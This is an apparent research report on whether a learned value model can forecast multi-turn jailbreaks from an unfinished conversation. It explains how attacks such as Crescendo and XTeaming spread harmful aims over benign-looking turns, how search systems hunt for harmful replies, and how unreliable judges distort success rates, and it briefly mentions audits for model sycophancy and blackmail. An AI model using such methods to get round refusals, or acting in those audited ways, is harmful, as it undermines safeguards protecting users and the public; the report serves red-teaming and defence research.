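# Can a learned value model predict whether a prompt will lead to a jailbreak later in a conversation?

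## What it means to predict a jailbreak from an unfinished conversation

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak uses carefully chosen words to get past the refusal. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", where the attacker is a user who sends messages to the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites weapon-building instructions as an example of what such a user may want.

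Some jailbreaks fit into one message, but in a multi-turn jailbreak the attacker spreads the work over several exchanges, and many of the messages look harmless when read alone. NIST traces the idea to Crescendo, an attack that uses seemingly benign prompts and adapts them to the model's answers. According to Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *MT-JailBench* runs several such attacks under the same conditions, the early turns set up a context, collect related information or bring the model into a cooperative frame, and the harmful aim may become clear only later. Someone who inspected the third of eight messages could therefore correctly judge it harmless even though it was part of an attack.

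That is why judging each message on its own works poorly. The question in this report is how likely a candidate next message in an unfinished conversation is to lead to a jailbreak, either immediately or several turns later.

### Attacker, target and judge

Developers and researchers look for jailbreaks through red teaming, which NIST defines as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. In automated red teaming, an attacker model writes prompts for the target, which is the language model under test. A judge, which can be a model or a person, scores how close the target's responses come to the harmful content sought.

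The attacker policy is the rule that picks the next prompt. It can be simple, and it doesn't have to be a model. According to *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey that puts the field's attacks into one notation, attackers in the literature include human operators, fixed templates, auxiliary language models, optimisers and teams of cooperating models. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) divides automated attackers into those that search during the conversation, adapting to each reply, and those that learn a policy from training.

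The definition of success must also be set in advance. Li and colleagues set a maximum number of turns and a threshold for the judge's score. The attack succeeds at the first turn where the score reaches the threshold, and it fails if the turns run out first. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same attack outputs to different judges (two with yes-or-no outputs and one with a five-point harm scale), the measured success changed substantially because the judges had different cutoffs between failure, partial progress and success. Changing the limits on turns and retries also affected the results enough to change the ranking of the attacks.

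Predicting a jailbreak from an unfinished conversation means predicting whether a particular attacker, talking to a particular target model, will get, within a set number of turns, a reply that a particular judge scores at or above a set threshold. Changing any of these conditions can change the correct answer, even if the conversation so far is the same.

### The conversation as a decision process

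A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a series of choices whose results are partly random. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) uses one to train an attacker by hierarchical reinforcement learning, and *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) uses one to guide audits for a wider range of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy and blackmail. The process has the same parts in both papers.

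The state $s_t$ is everything so far: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the $t$ completed exchanges. The action $u_{t+1}$ is the next user prompt. The decision-maker here is the attacker, and the target belongs to the environment in which the attacker acts. The transition is the target's reply $a_{t+1}$, which the target generates at random, one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

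$$P(a\mid s,u)=\prod_i P(\tau_i\mid s,\,u,\,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{i-1})$$

Adding the prompt and the reply to the transcript gives the next state, $s_{t+1}$. Because of the random draw, the same prompt sent twice from the same state can lead to different conversations.

The reward $r(s)$ comes from the judge's score at the latest exchange. "Reward" is a technical term here and doesn't imply approval, since attackers and auditors want it to be high. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the process ends at the turn limit $N$. Belaire and colleagues point out that this process is hard to learn from because the reward for a successful attack arrives only at the end of a long conversation, and there are unlimited possible prompts and replies.

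Now the value of a state can have an exact definition. Write $s'$ for the state that follows $s$ after one more prompt $u$ and reply $a$. For an attacker who chooses prompts by a fixed policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi}(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\;a\sim P(\cdot\mid s,u)}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

In words: the value of a conversation is its present score plus the discounted average value of the conversations it may turn into, with the average running over the prompts this attacker might send and the replies the target might give. At the turn limit the second term drops out. For the best possible attacker, a maximum over prompts replaces the average:

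$$V^{*}(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\max_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P(\cdot\mid s,u)}\big[V^{*}(s')\big]$$

Jao and Lampinen give both equations in this form. The maximum is over the prompts only, because even the best attacker can't choose the target's replies.

The value of a prompt, Q, is the piece inside these equations that concerns one particular $u$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,u)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P(\cdot\mid s,u)}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big],\qquad Q^{*}(s,u)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P(\cdot\mid s,u)}\big[V^{*}(s')\big]$$

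These values are not yet probabilities. A sum of judge scores over ten turns can exceed 1, and with a discount of 0.9, a jailbreak that is certain to happen five turns from now has a value of only $0.9^5$, or 0.59. The value becomes a probability if $\gamma$ is 1, the reward is 1 at the first turn where the judge's score reaches the threshold and zero at every other turn, and the conversation stops once the threshold is reached. Then $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that this attacker succeeds before the turns run out. Before a jailbreak occurs, $r(s)$ is zero, $V^{\pi}$ is the average of $Q^{\pi}$ over the attacker's prompts, and $V^{*}$ is the largest $Q^{*}$. The state also has to record how many turns remain, since the same transcript has a lower value with one turn left than with ten.

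Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of the tested harmful requests for which the attack works. This rate estimates $V^{\pi}$ at the empty conversation, averaged over the requests. Predicting a jailbreak from an unfinished conversation means estimating $V^{\pi}$ at a later point, when the transcript has already ruled out some continuations.

In a Markov process, the next state depends only on the present state and action. This holds almost by construction for the target, since the state contains all the text the target reads. It holds less well for the attacker. In the notation of Li and colleagues, an attacker carries a strategy from turn to turn, and sometimes information from parallel conversations with the same target, and neither appears in the transcript. Two attackers with different plans can produce identical text up to turn four. A value computed from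 the text alone averages over such plans, in the proportions the policy $\pi$ implies. Some attacks also split the harmful request across separate sessions and combine the answers outside them. No single conversation then contains the event to predict, so the state would have to cover all the linked sessions for V to be useful.

### The value of a prompt before the reply

Answering the question in the title requires Q, because the model has to predict, before the target has replied, what sending a given prompt will lead to.

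The estimate depends on whether it is made before or after the target replies. Suppose the target goes along with a prompt half the time, and those conversations end in a jailbreak 70% of the time. The other half of the time it deflects, and the chance of a later jailbreak falls to 10%. The Q of this prompt is $0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.1=0.40$. Once the reply has arrived, 0.40 is wrong in both cases, because the value of the new state is either 0.70 or 0.10, and a reader of the reply can tell which. Estimating V after the reply is therefore easier than estimating Q before it, because the estimator can read the target's reaction instead of having to predict it.

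A method that estimates V well may not estimate Q well. Jao and Lampinen send each candidate prompt to the target and then score the resulting conversation, so they estimate V. The high-level value function of Belaire and colleagues makes its estimate before the target replies, but its input is a guide, a short text that describes the strategy or style for the next prompt, and the prompt itself is written later. The function therefore estimates the value of an approach, averaged over the ways the attacker model might phrase it.

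We can estimate Q from V by drawing several replies to the same prompt, estimating V after each one, and taking the average, as in the formula for Q. This requires access to the target, which must generate a reply for each draw. To avoid generating these replies, we have to learn Q directly.

### Detection and prediction

A detector scores what is already present in a conversation, while a value function predicts what will follow. Both produce a number between 0 and 1 at each turn, and both numbers may be labeled "risk". The two scores agree once a conversation has plainly gone wrong, but they differ before that point.

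The prompt with the 40% chance (prompt B) is bland, and a detector gives the conversation a score of 0 after B is added. Prompt A is cruder. The detector scores it at 0.3 because it has some of the features the detector is meant to flag. But A also tends to make the target more cautious, and only 5% of the conversations that continue from it end in a jailbreak.

| | Score for what is present | Chance of later success |
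|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.3 | 5% |
| Prompt B | 0 | 40% |

A detector ranks A above B and a value function ranks B above A. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The detector measures how suspicious the text is, and A is more suspicious. The value function estimates where the conversation is heading, and making the detector more accurate at its own task would not provide that estimate.

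The same two prompts show how much V depends on the attacker. Suppose A and B are the only options and the percentages are the same for every attacker. If an attacker picks A nine times in ten, the state's value is $0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.40=0.085$. The best attacker always picks B, which gives the same transcript a value of 0.40, nearly five times as high. A model trained on the first attacker's conversations could be perfectly accurate about them, yet its low estimate could lead an auditor with better judgement to conclude wrongly that this branch was hardly worth pursuing.

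The choice of reward can also change the ranking. Suppose the reward is the judge's graded score at every turn, with a discount of 0.9, as in Jao and Lampinen's formulation. The reply to A scores 0.3 and the reply to B scores 0. A later jailbreak scores 1 and has probability 0.05 after A and 0.4 after B. If the jailbreak comes one turn after the reply, B ranks higher, by 0.36 to 0.345. If it comes two turns after, A ranks higher, by 0.34 to 0.32, even though the probabilities are the same. The order changes because the discount shrinks the later reward while the partial score counts in full. A value function that learned to predict a discounted sum therefore may not rank prompts by their probability of leading to a jailbreak.

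Some existing detectors are also partly predictors. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) labels each conversation as safe or jailbreak, but also describes a streaming setting in which the detector produces a risk score at every turn and gets credit for raising an alarm early. A model that learns to guess the final label from the first few turns comes close to estimating V for the mixture of attackers that produced the data. How close it comes depends on what the label means, and the same paper notes that in some datasets a positive label means that the assistant produced disallowed content, while in others it means only that the user was trying to get it. With the second kind of label, a high score at turn three predicts or recognises bad intent, and a conversation gets the same label whether the target would eventually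 give way or refuse to the end.

### Who wants the estimate

Auditors have the most direct use for these predictions. An automated audit explores a tree of possible conversations and must choose at each step which branch to continue. In Petri, an auditing tool that Jao and Lampinen take as their starting point, a language model plays the user and decides whether to continue or return to an earlier point. Each decision depends on an implicit guess at V. Asking a strong model to score every branch makes the guess explicit, but the model has to read the transcript each time, and the cost limits how much of the tree the audit can cover. A cheaper estimate would let the audit cover more of the tree for the same money. An auditor wants to know whether the bad behaviour is reachable at all, so the natural target is $V^{*}$ or, failing that, V under the auditor's own policy.

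Evaluators who compare models or attacks work with a fixed number of turns, retries and restarts. Zhang and colleagues treat the part of an attack that manages these as a separate component, a controller that decides after each reply whether to advance, retry the turn, go back to an earlier one or give up. Better forecasts would let the controller drop hopeless conversations sooner. They would also change what the evaluation measures, because an attacker guided by a value estimate follows a different policy, and its success rate applies to that policy. An evaluator can use forecasts to find more jailbreaks or to estimate how often an unassisted attacker succeeds, but the raw count from a guided search does not measure the unassisted success rate.

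Defenders are in a different position because they do not know what the user wants. Li and colleagues strictly separate the judge, which scores an output against a known harmful objective, from the monitor that a deployed system can actually run. The monitor has only the text of the conversation, and perhaps only the current turn. For a defender, $V^{*}$ is close to useless. A user chatting about baking bread can switch to the best known attack in the next message, so the conversation's $V^{*}$ is about as high as that of a fresh chat, unless few turns remain or the earlier talk somehow interferes with the attack. A monitor that blocked conversations with high $V^{*}$ would therefore block harmless ones. A defender can instead use the value under the actual mix of people who use the system, most of whom have no attack in mind.

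False alarms also do harm. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) warns that aggressive intervention can make an assistant refuse too much and become less useful. The paper's monitor, TrajSafe, takes the same inputs as Q, reading the conversation and the user's newest message before the assistant answers. But it outputs an action, ranging from leaving the exchange alone, through probing the user's intent, to an explicit refusal. The assistant then writes its reply using the monitor's feedback, so the transition differs from that of the target alone. A Q estimated without the monitor will therefore be too high wherever the monitor makes a jailbreak less likely.

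A defender who controls the system can also wait until the assistant has drafted its reply but the user has not seen it. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest turn at which delivering the draft would make the conversation as a whole sufficient to enable harmful action. Waiting for the draft removes the uncertainty about how the target will react, but the system has to generate a reply that it may never send. The test also requires less foresight than Q, because it considers only what the user would have after this one reply, not what the user would do with ten more turns. An outside attacker or auditor cannot get the draft without sending the prompt.

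## Why the true value of a prompt cannot be looked up

Once the attacker, target, judge and turn limit are fixed, the value of a prompt is a definite number. But nobody has a table of these numbers, and for most prompts nobody could compute the value exactly, even when the conversation is just one prompt and one reply.

### One prompt and one reply

For a single reply, the value of a prompt is the total probability of all the replies that the judge would count as a jailbreak. Let $J(u,a)$ be 1 if reply $a$ to prompt $u$ is a jailbreak and 0 if it isn't. Then

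$$Q(u)=\sum_{a}P(a\mid u)\,J(u,a)$$

The sum runs over every reply the target could write. The number of possible replies depends on the decoding strategy, the rule that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so there is only one possible reply to judge. Deployed models usually draw tokens at random. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a model chooses among ten candidates at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible replies of only 20 tokens. A computer that judged a billion replies a second would need about 3,000 years to judge them all.

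Lin and colleagues therefore pose a narrower question, the jailbreak oracle problem. Given a model, a prompt, a decoding strategy and a judge, does any reply exist that counts as a jailbreak and is also likely enough to matter? "Likely enough" is awkward to define, because every added token makes a reply less probable. A fixed cutoff would either exclude all long replies or admit absurdly unlikely short ones. Their threshold moves with the length. They take $L_n$, the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of a reply that the model draws at random, and multiply it by a small number $\varepsilon$:

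$$\tau(n)=\varepsilon\,L_n$$

The oracle then looks for a reply with $J(u,a)=1$ and $P(a\mid u)\ge\tau(|a|)$, where $|a|$ is the length of the reply. In most of the experiments $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-4}$, so a qualifying reply can be up to 10,000 times less likely than a typical reply of the same length. By Lin and colleagues' definition, such a reply can be much rarer than the jailbreak they describe, which may appear once in 10,000 generations, because any particular typical reply already has a small probability.

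If the search finds a harmful reply, the answer is "yes", and anyone can check that reply. If it finds none, the answer is "no" only if the search has gone through every reply above the threshold. If it runs out of time first, the answer is unknown.

Even a definite answer doesn't give the prompt's value. Suppose a typical reply has a probability of $10^{-6}$, which puts the threshold at $10^{-10}$. One harmful reply with probability $10^{-9}$ is enough for a "yes", although Q may be only one in a billion. Q can also be high when the answer is "no", because 5% of the model's replies could be harmful but spread over more than half a billion wordings, each with a probability below the threshold.

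Lin and colleagues built a system called BOA to search for such replies. It first samples ten replies in the ordinary way, since some prompts produce a jailbreak easily. If none qualifies, BOA searches the tree of partial replies. It scores a partial reply by continuing it several times and averaging a judge's grades of the continuations, then extends the partial reply with the best score. It also tries unlikely opening words more often than the model would, because the most likely openings tend to lead to refusals. Even the search for a single reply therefore relies on a kind of value estimate, over tokens instead of turns.

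The tests used 128 harmful requests and eight open models from 2023 to 2025, with ten minutes of search per request. BOA found a jailbreak for 7% of the requests on Llama 2 7B and for 95% on Vicuna 7B. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found one for 24.2%, about twice the 11.7% for plain random sampling with the same number of tokens.

Lin and colleagues report that between 41% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 70% (Llama 3.1 8B) of searches timed out. This range can't include Vicuna, because BOA found jailbreaks for more than 95% of the requests on that model. If the rates are shares of all 128 requests, then on the 8B model BOA found a jailbreak for 31, ran out of time on 89 and ruled one out for only 8. The 8B model had an average of only 2.33 eligible tokens per step, but its refusals were about 23 tokens long, which gives $2.33^{23}$, or about 280 million, paths.

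The results also depend on the settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, lowering $\varepsilon$ from 1 to $10^{-8}$ raised the share of requests with a jailbreak from 12.5% to 31%. Changing the decoding strategy had a much larger effect. By default, this model draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%, which can leave little besides refusals. When it drew from a fixed number of candidates instead, however improbable, BOA found jailbreaks for more than 90% of the requests. The target must therefore include the model's decoding settings, since a value estimated under one setting may be badly wrong under another.

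Sampling replies at random can still give an estimate of Q. If 40% of the replies to a prompt are harmful, a hundred samples will usually estimate Q to within ten percentage points. If one in 10,000 is harmful, a hundred samples will include no harmful replies 99% of the time, and it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### From one reply to a conversation

Lin and colleagues restrict the oracle to a single turn and leave longer conversations, which would also require modeling the user, to future work. If an attacker picks one of just ten prompts at each of three turns, and the target can answer each in $10^{20}$ ways, there are $10^{63}$ possible conversations. Real attackers have far more than ten options. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the ones worth sending at turn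 three depend on what the target wrote at turn two.

Computing $V^{*}$, the value under the best possible attacker, requires taking a maximum over all the prompts the attacker could send at every turn. A search can only give a lower bound. If an attack works 30% of the time, $V^{*}$ is at least 0.3, but failing to find a better attack is only weak evidence that none exists.

Even the lower bound is easy to get wrong. Suppose an auditor runs ten conversations for each of 100 prompts, and every prompt leads to a jailbreak 10% of the time. There is a 72% chance that at least one prompt will succeed four or more times. An auditor who uses the best observed rate as the lower bound would then report at least 0.4, even though every prompt has a true value of 0.1. Rerunning the highest-scoring prompt on fresh conversations corrects the mistake.

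The value under one fixed attacker, $V^{\pi}$, involves no such maximum. Anyone who can run that attacker can estimate it by playing conversations forward, though this takes compute. But the estimate holds only for that attacker with that budget. Zhang and colleagues ran five published attacks twice, once with up to 50 exchanges, and once with at most ten exchanges, no restarts and at most three retries per turn. Against Llama 3 8B, the success rate of XTeaming, an attack that uses several cooperating models, fell from 76.6% to 45.3% under the tighter limits, while Crescendo's fell from 61.0% to 57.9%.

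Retries have such a strong effect because small chances add up. A prompt that works with probability $p$ on one try works at least once in $K$ independent tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this to a published attack that drew 392 replies per request, and with $p=0.01$ the result is 98%. So the same prompt has a value of 0.01 for an attacker who can send it once and 0.98 for one who can send it 392 times. They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak technique, 50 times each, with very random decoding. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier comparison that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model.

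### What the transcript leaves out

The outcome of an unfinished conversation depends partly on facts that are not in its text, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not determine it from the text alone.

The true value of a prompt depends partly on what the user wants. The judge knows the harmful goal, but the transcript may not reveal it until late in the attack. Suppose 1,000 people have had exactly the same four exchanges about chemistry, ten of them want a harmful answer, and half of those ten will get it. The correct estimate from the text is 0.005 for everyone. If their intent were known, it would be 0.5 for each of the ten and zero for the other 990.

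The later prompts are also missing. Some attackers plan all their prompts before the conversation starts, but only the attacker can see them. Others, including Crescendo and XTeaming, write each prompt after reading the target's last reply, so the later prompts don't exist yet. The planned attacks in the benchmark also revise a prompt when it fails, so their prompts aren't completely fixed in advance either.

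The target's replies also vary by chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, under five random seeds and four temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). A judge labelled every reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 replies.

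Part of that variation comes from changing the temperature, which a deployed system might hold constant. With the temperature held at 1.0, 13% to 24% of the requests still changed label across the five seeds. At temperature zero, where decoding is greedy and the same prompt should always produce the same reply, 5% to 12% did. Larsen attributes these remaining changes to tiny differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge. On real hardware, the oracle problem is therefore slightly harder than expected even in its easy case, where only one reply should be possible.

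Most requests in that study received the same label every time, and all were single requests with no attack applied. A multi-turn attack adds randomness at every turn. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) ran one attack three times with identical settings on the same 42 combinations of model and harmful goal. By the paper's stricter criterion, the attack succeeded in 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6% of cases. With only 42 attempts per run, chance alone can easily produce a spread of 12 percentage points.

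### Why a perfect estimate is still a probability

Suppose an estimator always output the exact Q of a prompt. If it output 0.4, the conversation would then either end in a jailbreak or not, and neither result would show that the estimate was wrong.

This limits how accurate any forecast can look. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for none. On prompts with a value of 0.4, the perfect estimator has an average error of $0.4\times0.6^2+0.6\times0.4^2=0.24$, and no forecast made from the same information can do better, even with more data or computing power. Always answering "no jailbreak" would be right 60% of the time but have an average error of 0.40.

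More information, such as the attacker's plan, could lower the error, but a deployed monitor doesn't have it. To turn 0.4 into a verdict, someone has to pick a cutoff, and the right cutoff depends on how harmful a missed jailbreak is compared with a false alarm, which can't be determined from the conversation either.

### The judge is part of the problem

All of this assumes that the judge is right about what counts as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion, which could be an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks the developer's policy, from the judge used to approximate it. Researchers want to draw conclusions about the true criterion, but they usually have access only to the judge.

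The effect of the judge's errors is simple to calculate. Let $\alpha$ be the true probability of a jailbreak, TPR the share of real jailbreaks that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The judge will then report a jailbreak with probability

$$P(J=1)=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Shen, Toyoda and Leung use a panel of three models as a judge. In a pilot on 34 replies with human labels, the panel caught about 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. The pilot is too small for these rates to be used to correct the judge's verdicts, but if they were accurate, a prompt with a true value of 0.10 would appear to have a value of 0.42, and one with a true value of 0.40 would appear to have a value of 0.60. A value function trained on these verdicts would learn the inflated values, and more training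 data from the same judge would not reveal the error.

The two prompts are still in the right order because the example uses the same error rates for both. If the error rates differ, the order can change. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true success probability of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge makes a different mix of errors on the two systems.

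Something similar seems to happen with real attacks. Each attack in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues comes with its own judge. They compared the success rate under that judge with the rate when three different judges all had to agree. These are the results against GPT-4o:

| Attack | Its own judge | All three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 72.6% |
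| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% |

Requiring judges to agree can only lower an attack's success rate, so a drop doesn't prove that the original judge was wrong. But the drops vary widely between attacks. Foot-In-The-Door's rate falls 69 points, taking it from third place to last, while Crescendo's falls nine points and it moves from fourth to second. The two attacks with the largest drops were both originally scored by permissive yes-or-no judges. A value function trained on Foot-In-The-Door conversations would get very different labels from one judge than from three.

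Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Shen, Toyoda and Leung applied two criteria to the same panel's verdicts. The lenient criterion counts a reply as a success if it passes at least one of three critical checks: completeness, real values instead of placeholders, and operational detail. The strict criterion requires all three. Over the three runs, the success rate was 97.6% to 100% under the lenient criterion and 66.7% to 78.6% under the strict one, a gap of 19 to 33 points. A forecast of "jailbreak" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the criterion.

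Published studies disagree about how far an automated judge can be trusted. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that GPT-4 as a judge had 88% agreement with human labels, compared with 95% for human experts. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge Llama Guard 3 matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five of its errors were harmless replies that it labeled as jailbreaks. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels on outputs from several attacks and models, and concluded that the judges do only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

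The choice of replies explains much of the conflict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removes most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Near-chance accuracy on those outputs is compatible with the high agreement in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. But borderline replies matter most for forecasting, since multi-turn attacks produce many answers that comply in part.

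Judges also agree more on how models rank than on success rates or individual replies. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a keyword judge and a language-model judge to 38,947 replies from 79 models. The two give different success rates but rank the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, the success rates measured by two recent judges differ by about 30% on two of the target models. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests a defence against multi-turn attacks, finds only moderate correlation between judges on individual replies. Averaging over hundreds of replies per model can cancel many individual errors, so the ranking of models may change little when the judge changes. But a value function learns from the individual verdicts, where judges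 disagree more.

Long conversations make false alarms more likely. If an attack counts as successful once the judge flags any reply as a jailbreak, every turn adds another chance of wrongly flagging a harmless reply. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it would flag about 40% of entirely harmless ten-turn conversations at least once.

Search adds to the problem because an attacker that tries many prompts and keeps the ones that score well will also keep some that the judge scored too high by mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, benefits disproportionately from these false alarms. Shen, Toyoda and Leung acknowledge a related risk in their own work, where the panel that guides the attack also decides whether it succeeded. An auditor who chooses prompts with a value function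 trained on one judge's scores runs the same risk, and needs a different judge or a person to check the resulting jailbreaks.

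## How much the conversation so far tells about later turns

Even with a reliable judge, a forecast at turn three can use only the information in the first three turns. There is an exact way to measure how much that information is worth. Take all the conversations that reach turn three with the same attacker, target and judge, and let $p$ be the share that end in a jailbreak. A forecaster who ignores the text and always answers $p$ has an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. A forecaster who knows each conversation's true probability of a jailbreak, $V$, has a smaller error, and the difference is the variance of $V$:

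$$p(1-p)=\mathbb{E}[V(1-V)]+\mathrm{Var}(V)$$

Suppose the overall jailbreak rate $p$ is 0.5, so predicting 0.5 for every conversation gives a mean squared error of 0.25. If the chance of a later jailbreak, given the text so far, is 0.9 for half of the conversations and 0.1 for the other half, predicting those chances cuts the error to 0.09. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, the error falls only to 0.24, and no learned model could do better from the same text.

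Researchers who study multi-turn attacks have mostly measured things like how many of a successful attack's early prompts are necessary, or how the target responds to a rearranged conversation. Their results are only indirect evidence about the variance of $V$.

### The effective horizon

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson measured how much of the earlier conversation an attack still needs once the attacker has found it. They took the attacker's prompts from a finished conversation, dropped some from the beginning, and sent the rest word for word to the same target in a new conversation. The target wrote new replies, and a judge scored the result.

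Let $v_j$ be the judge's score at turn $j$ of the original conversation. Let $\tilde v_{j,k}$ be the score when only the last $k$ prompts up to that turn are replayed, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest drop in score that still counts as a match. The effective horizon is the length of the shortest replay that matches the original:

$$H_{\mathrm{eff}}=\min\{k : \tilde v_{j,k}\ge v_j-\varepsilon\}$$

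Dividing the horizon by $j$ gives a ratio that can be compared across conversations of different lengths. In one five-turn example from the paper, the scores on a five-point scale were 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. The last prompt scored only 4 when sent alone in a new conversation, but the last two together scored 5. The horizon is therefore 2, and the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4.

The experiments tested two attackers, each limited to five turns per conversation. XTeaming attacked Llama 3.3 70B. The attacker from *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small model trained to make the target's final reply as harmful as possible, attacked Llama 3.1 8B. On 200 harmful requests, successful two-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.73 for XTeaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack has a ratio of 0.5 if the last prompt was enough by itself and 1 otherwise, so the last prompt was enough in about 54%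 of these attacks for XTeaming and 64% for TROJail. For longer attacks, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6.

Few of XTeaming's successes in this sample took five turns, so Wei, Lee and Erichson repeated the test with 1,500 requests. The 111 attacks that succeeded in five turns had an average ratio of 0.512, or about 2.5 of the five prompts.

Failed attacks show a similar pattern. For these, the replay's target was the highest score the attack had reached before it went wrong. In the larger sample, failed attacks that peaked at 4 out of 5 had an average ratio of 0.729 when the peak came at turn two and 0.533 when it came at turn five.

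### Replay is not foresight

The replay starts with the late prompts already written, while a forecaster at turn two has to predict them, so the replay doesn't show that the first half of a conversation is of little use to a forecaster. Wei, Lee and Erichson similarly note that the early turns may have helped the attacker discover the later prompts, even if the target doesn't need to see those turns again.

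Early turns can help predict a jailbreak even when the jailbreak doesn't depend on them. An attacker might try three topics and then pursue the one the target discusses most freely. The final prompt might work in a fresh conversation, giving a horizon of 1, but an observer could still use the early replies to predict which topic the attacker will pursue, and perhaps whether any of the three is promising. Another attacker might follow a fixed script in which every prompt is necessary, so the horizon is the full conversation. If the target's early replies look the same whether the attack later succeeds or fails, the first half of that conversation would not help predict the outcome.

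If the last two prompts are enough to reproduce the result, Q for a known final prompt depends mainly on recent exchanges, and an estimator may lose little by ignoring the older ones. This short horizon is less informative about V at turn two, because V averages over prompts that the attacker has not written yet. The same paper also reports that a defence learns about equally well when later rewards have little or no influence on its training, but that defence still takes the whole conversation as input.

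Chance can also distort the measurement. Wei, Lee and Erichson acknowledge that repeated replays could give more robust estimates. Suppose a five-prompt attack works 90% of the time when replayed in full but only 20% of the time when any early prompt is missing. With one replay at each length, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the four shorter versions succeeds. The average measured ratio would be 0.66, although it should be close to 1 because the first prompt matters.

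Chance can also make the horizon look too long. Suppose the final prompt works one time in five, whatever comes before it. The final prompt alone then works as often as the whole conversation, so the ratio should be 0.2. But the shortest replay will often fail by chance, and the horizon will then be measured from a longer replay that happened to work. With one replay at each length, the average measured ratio is 0.51.

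That is almost exactly the ratio for the 111 five-turn attacks. The example shows that an average ratio of 0.51 could come from attacks that need half of their history or from attacks that need none of it but work unreliably. It doesn't prove anything about the 111 attacks themselves, because the 20% is invented.

Conversations where every replay fails could help to separate these explanations. They have no defined horizon. Even a replay with all the original prompts can fail, because the target's replies are new. In the example with a 20% chance, every replay would fail for about a third of the conversations. If attacks needed only half of their prompts and worked reliably with them, this would be rare. Leaving these conversations out of an average would also bias it towards attacks whose success is easy to repeat.

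### Harmfulness jumps, relevance climbs

A simpler way to forecast a jailbreak would be to score how harmful the latest reply is. Xiong and colleagues tested how well this score tracks the progress of an attack by comparing successful and failed conversations of various lengths. In the successful ones, the average score rose sharply only at the last turn, so halfway through it would have given little sign of the coming jailbreak.

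Part of the jump comes from how the conversations end. TROJail stops as soon as a reply's score reaches the threshold for success, so the last score in a successful conversation must be the highest. The earlier scores don't have to stay flat, though. With the threshold of 0.9 used in the main experiments, a conversation could also score 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.95.

The choice of judge may explain some of the flatness. A classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless replies often gives scores near 0 or 1, so its scores show little partial progress. On the five-point scale in the replay example, the score had already reached 4 by turn three. Intermediate scores may therefore be more useful with a graded judge, although judges disagree most about partly compliant replies. A high intermediate score also does not guarantee success, since some failed XTeaming attacks peaked at 4.

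Xiong and colleagues also measured how relevant each reply was to the attacker's original request. They converted both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated how closely the two embeddings pointed in the same direction. Relevance rose gradually from turn to turn in successful conversations but not in failed ones. On average, relevance therefore gives an earlier signal than harmfulness.

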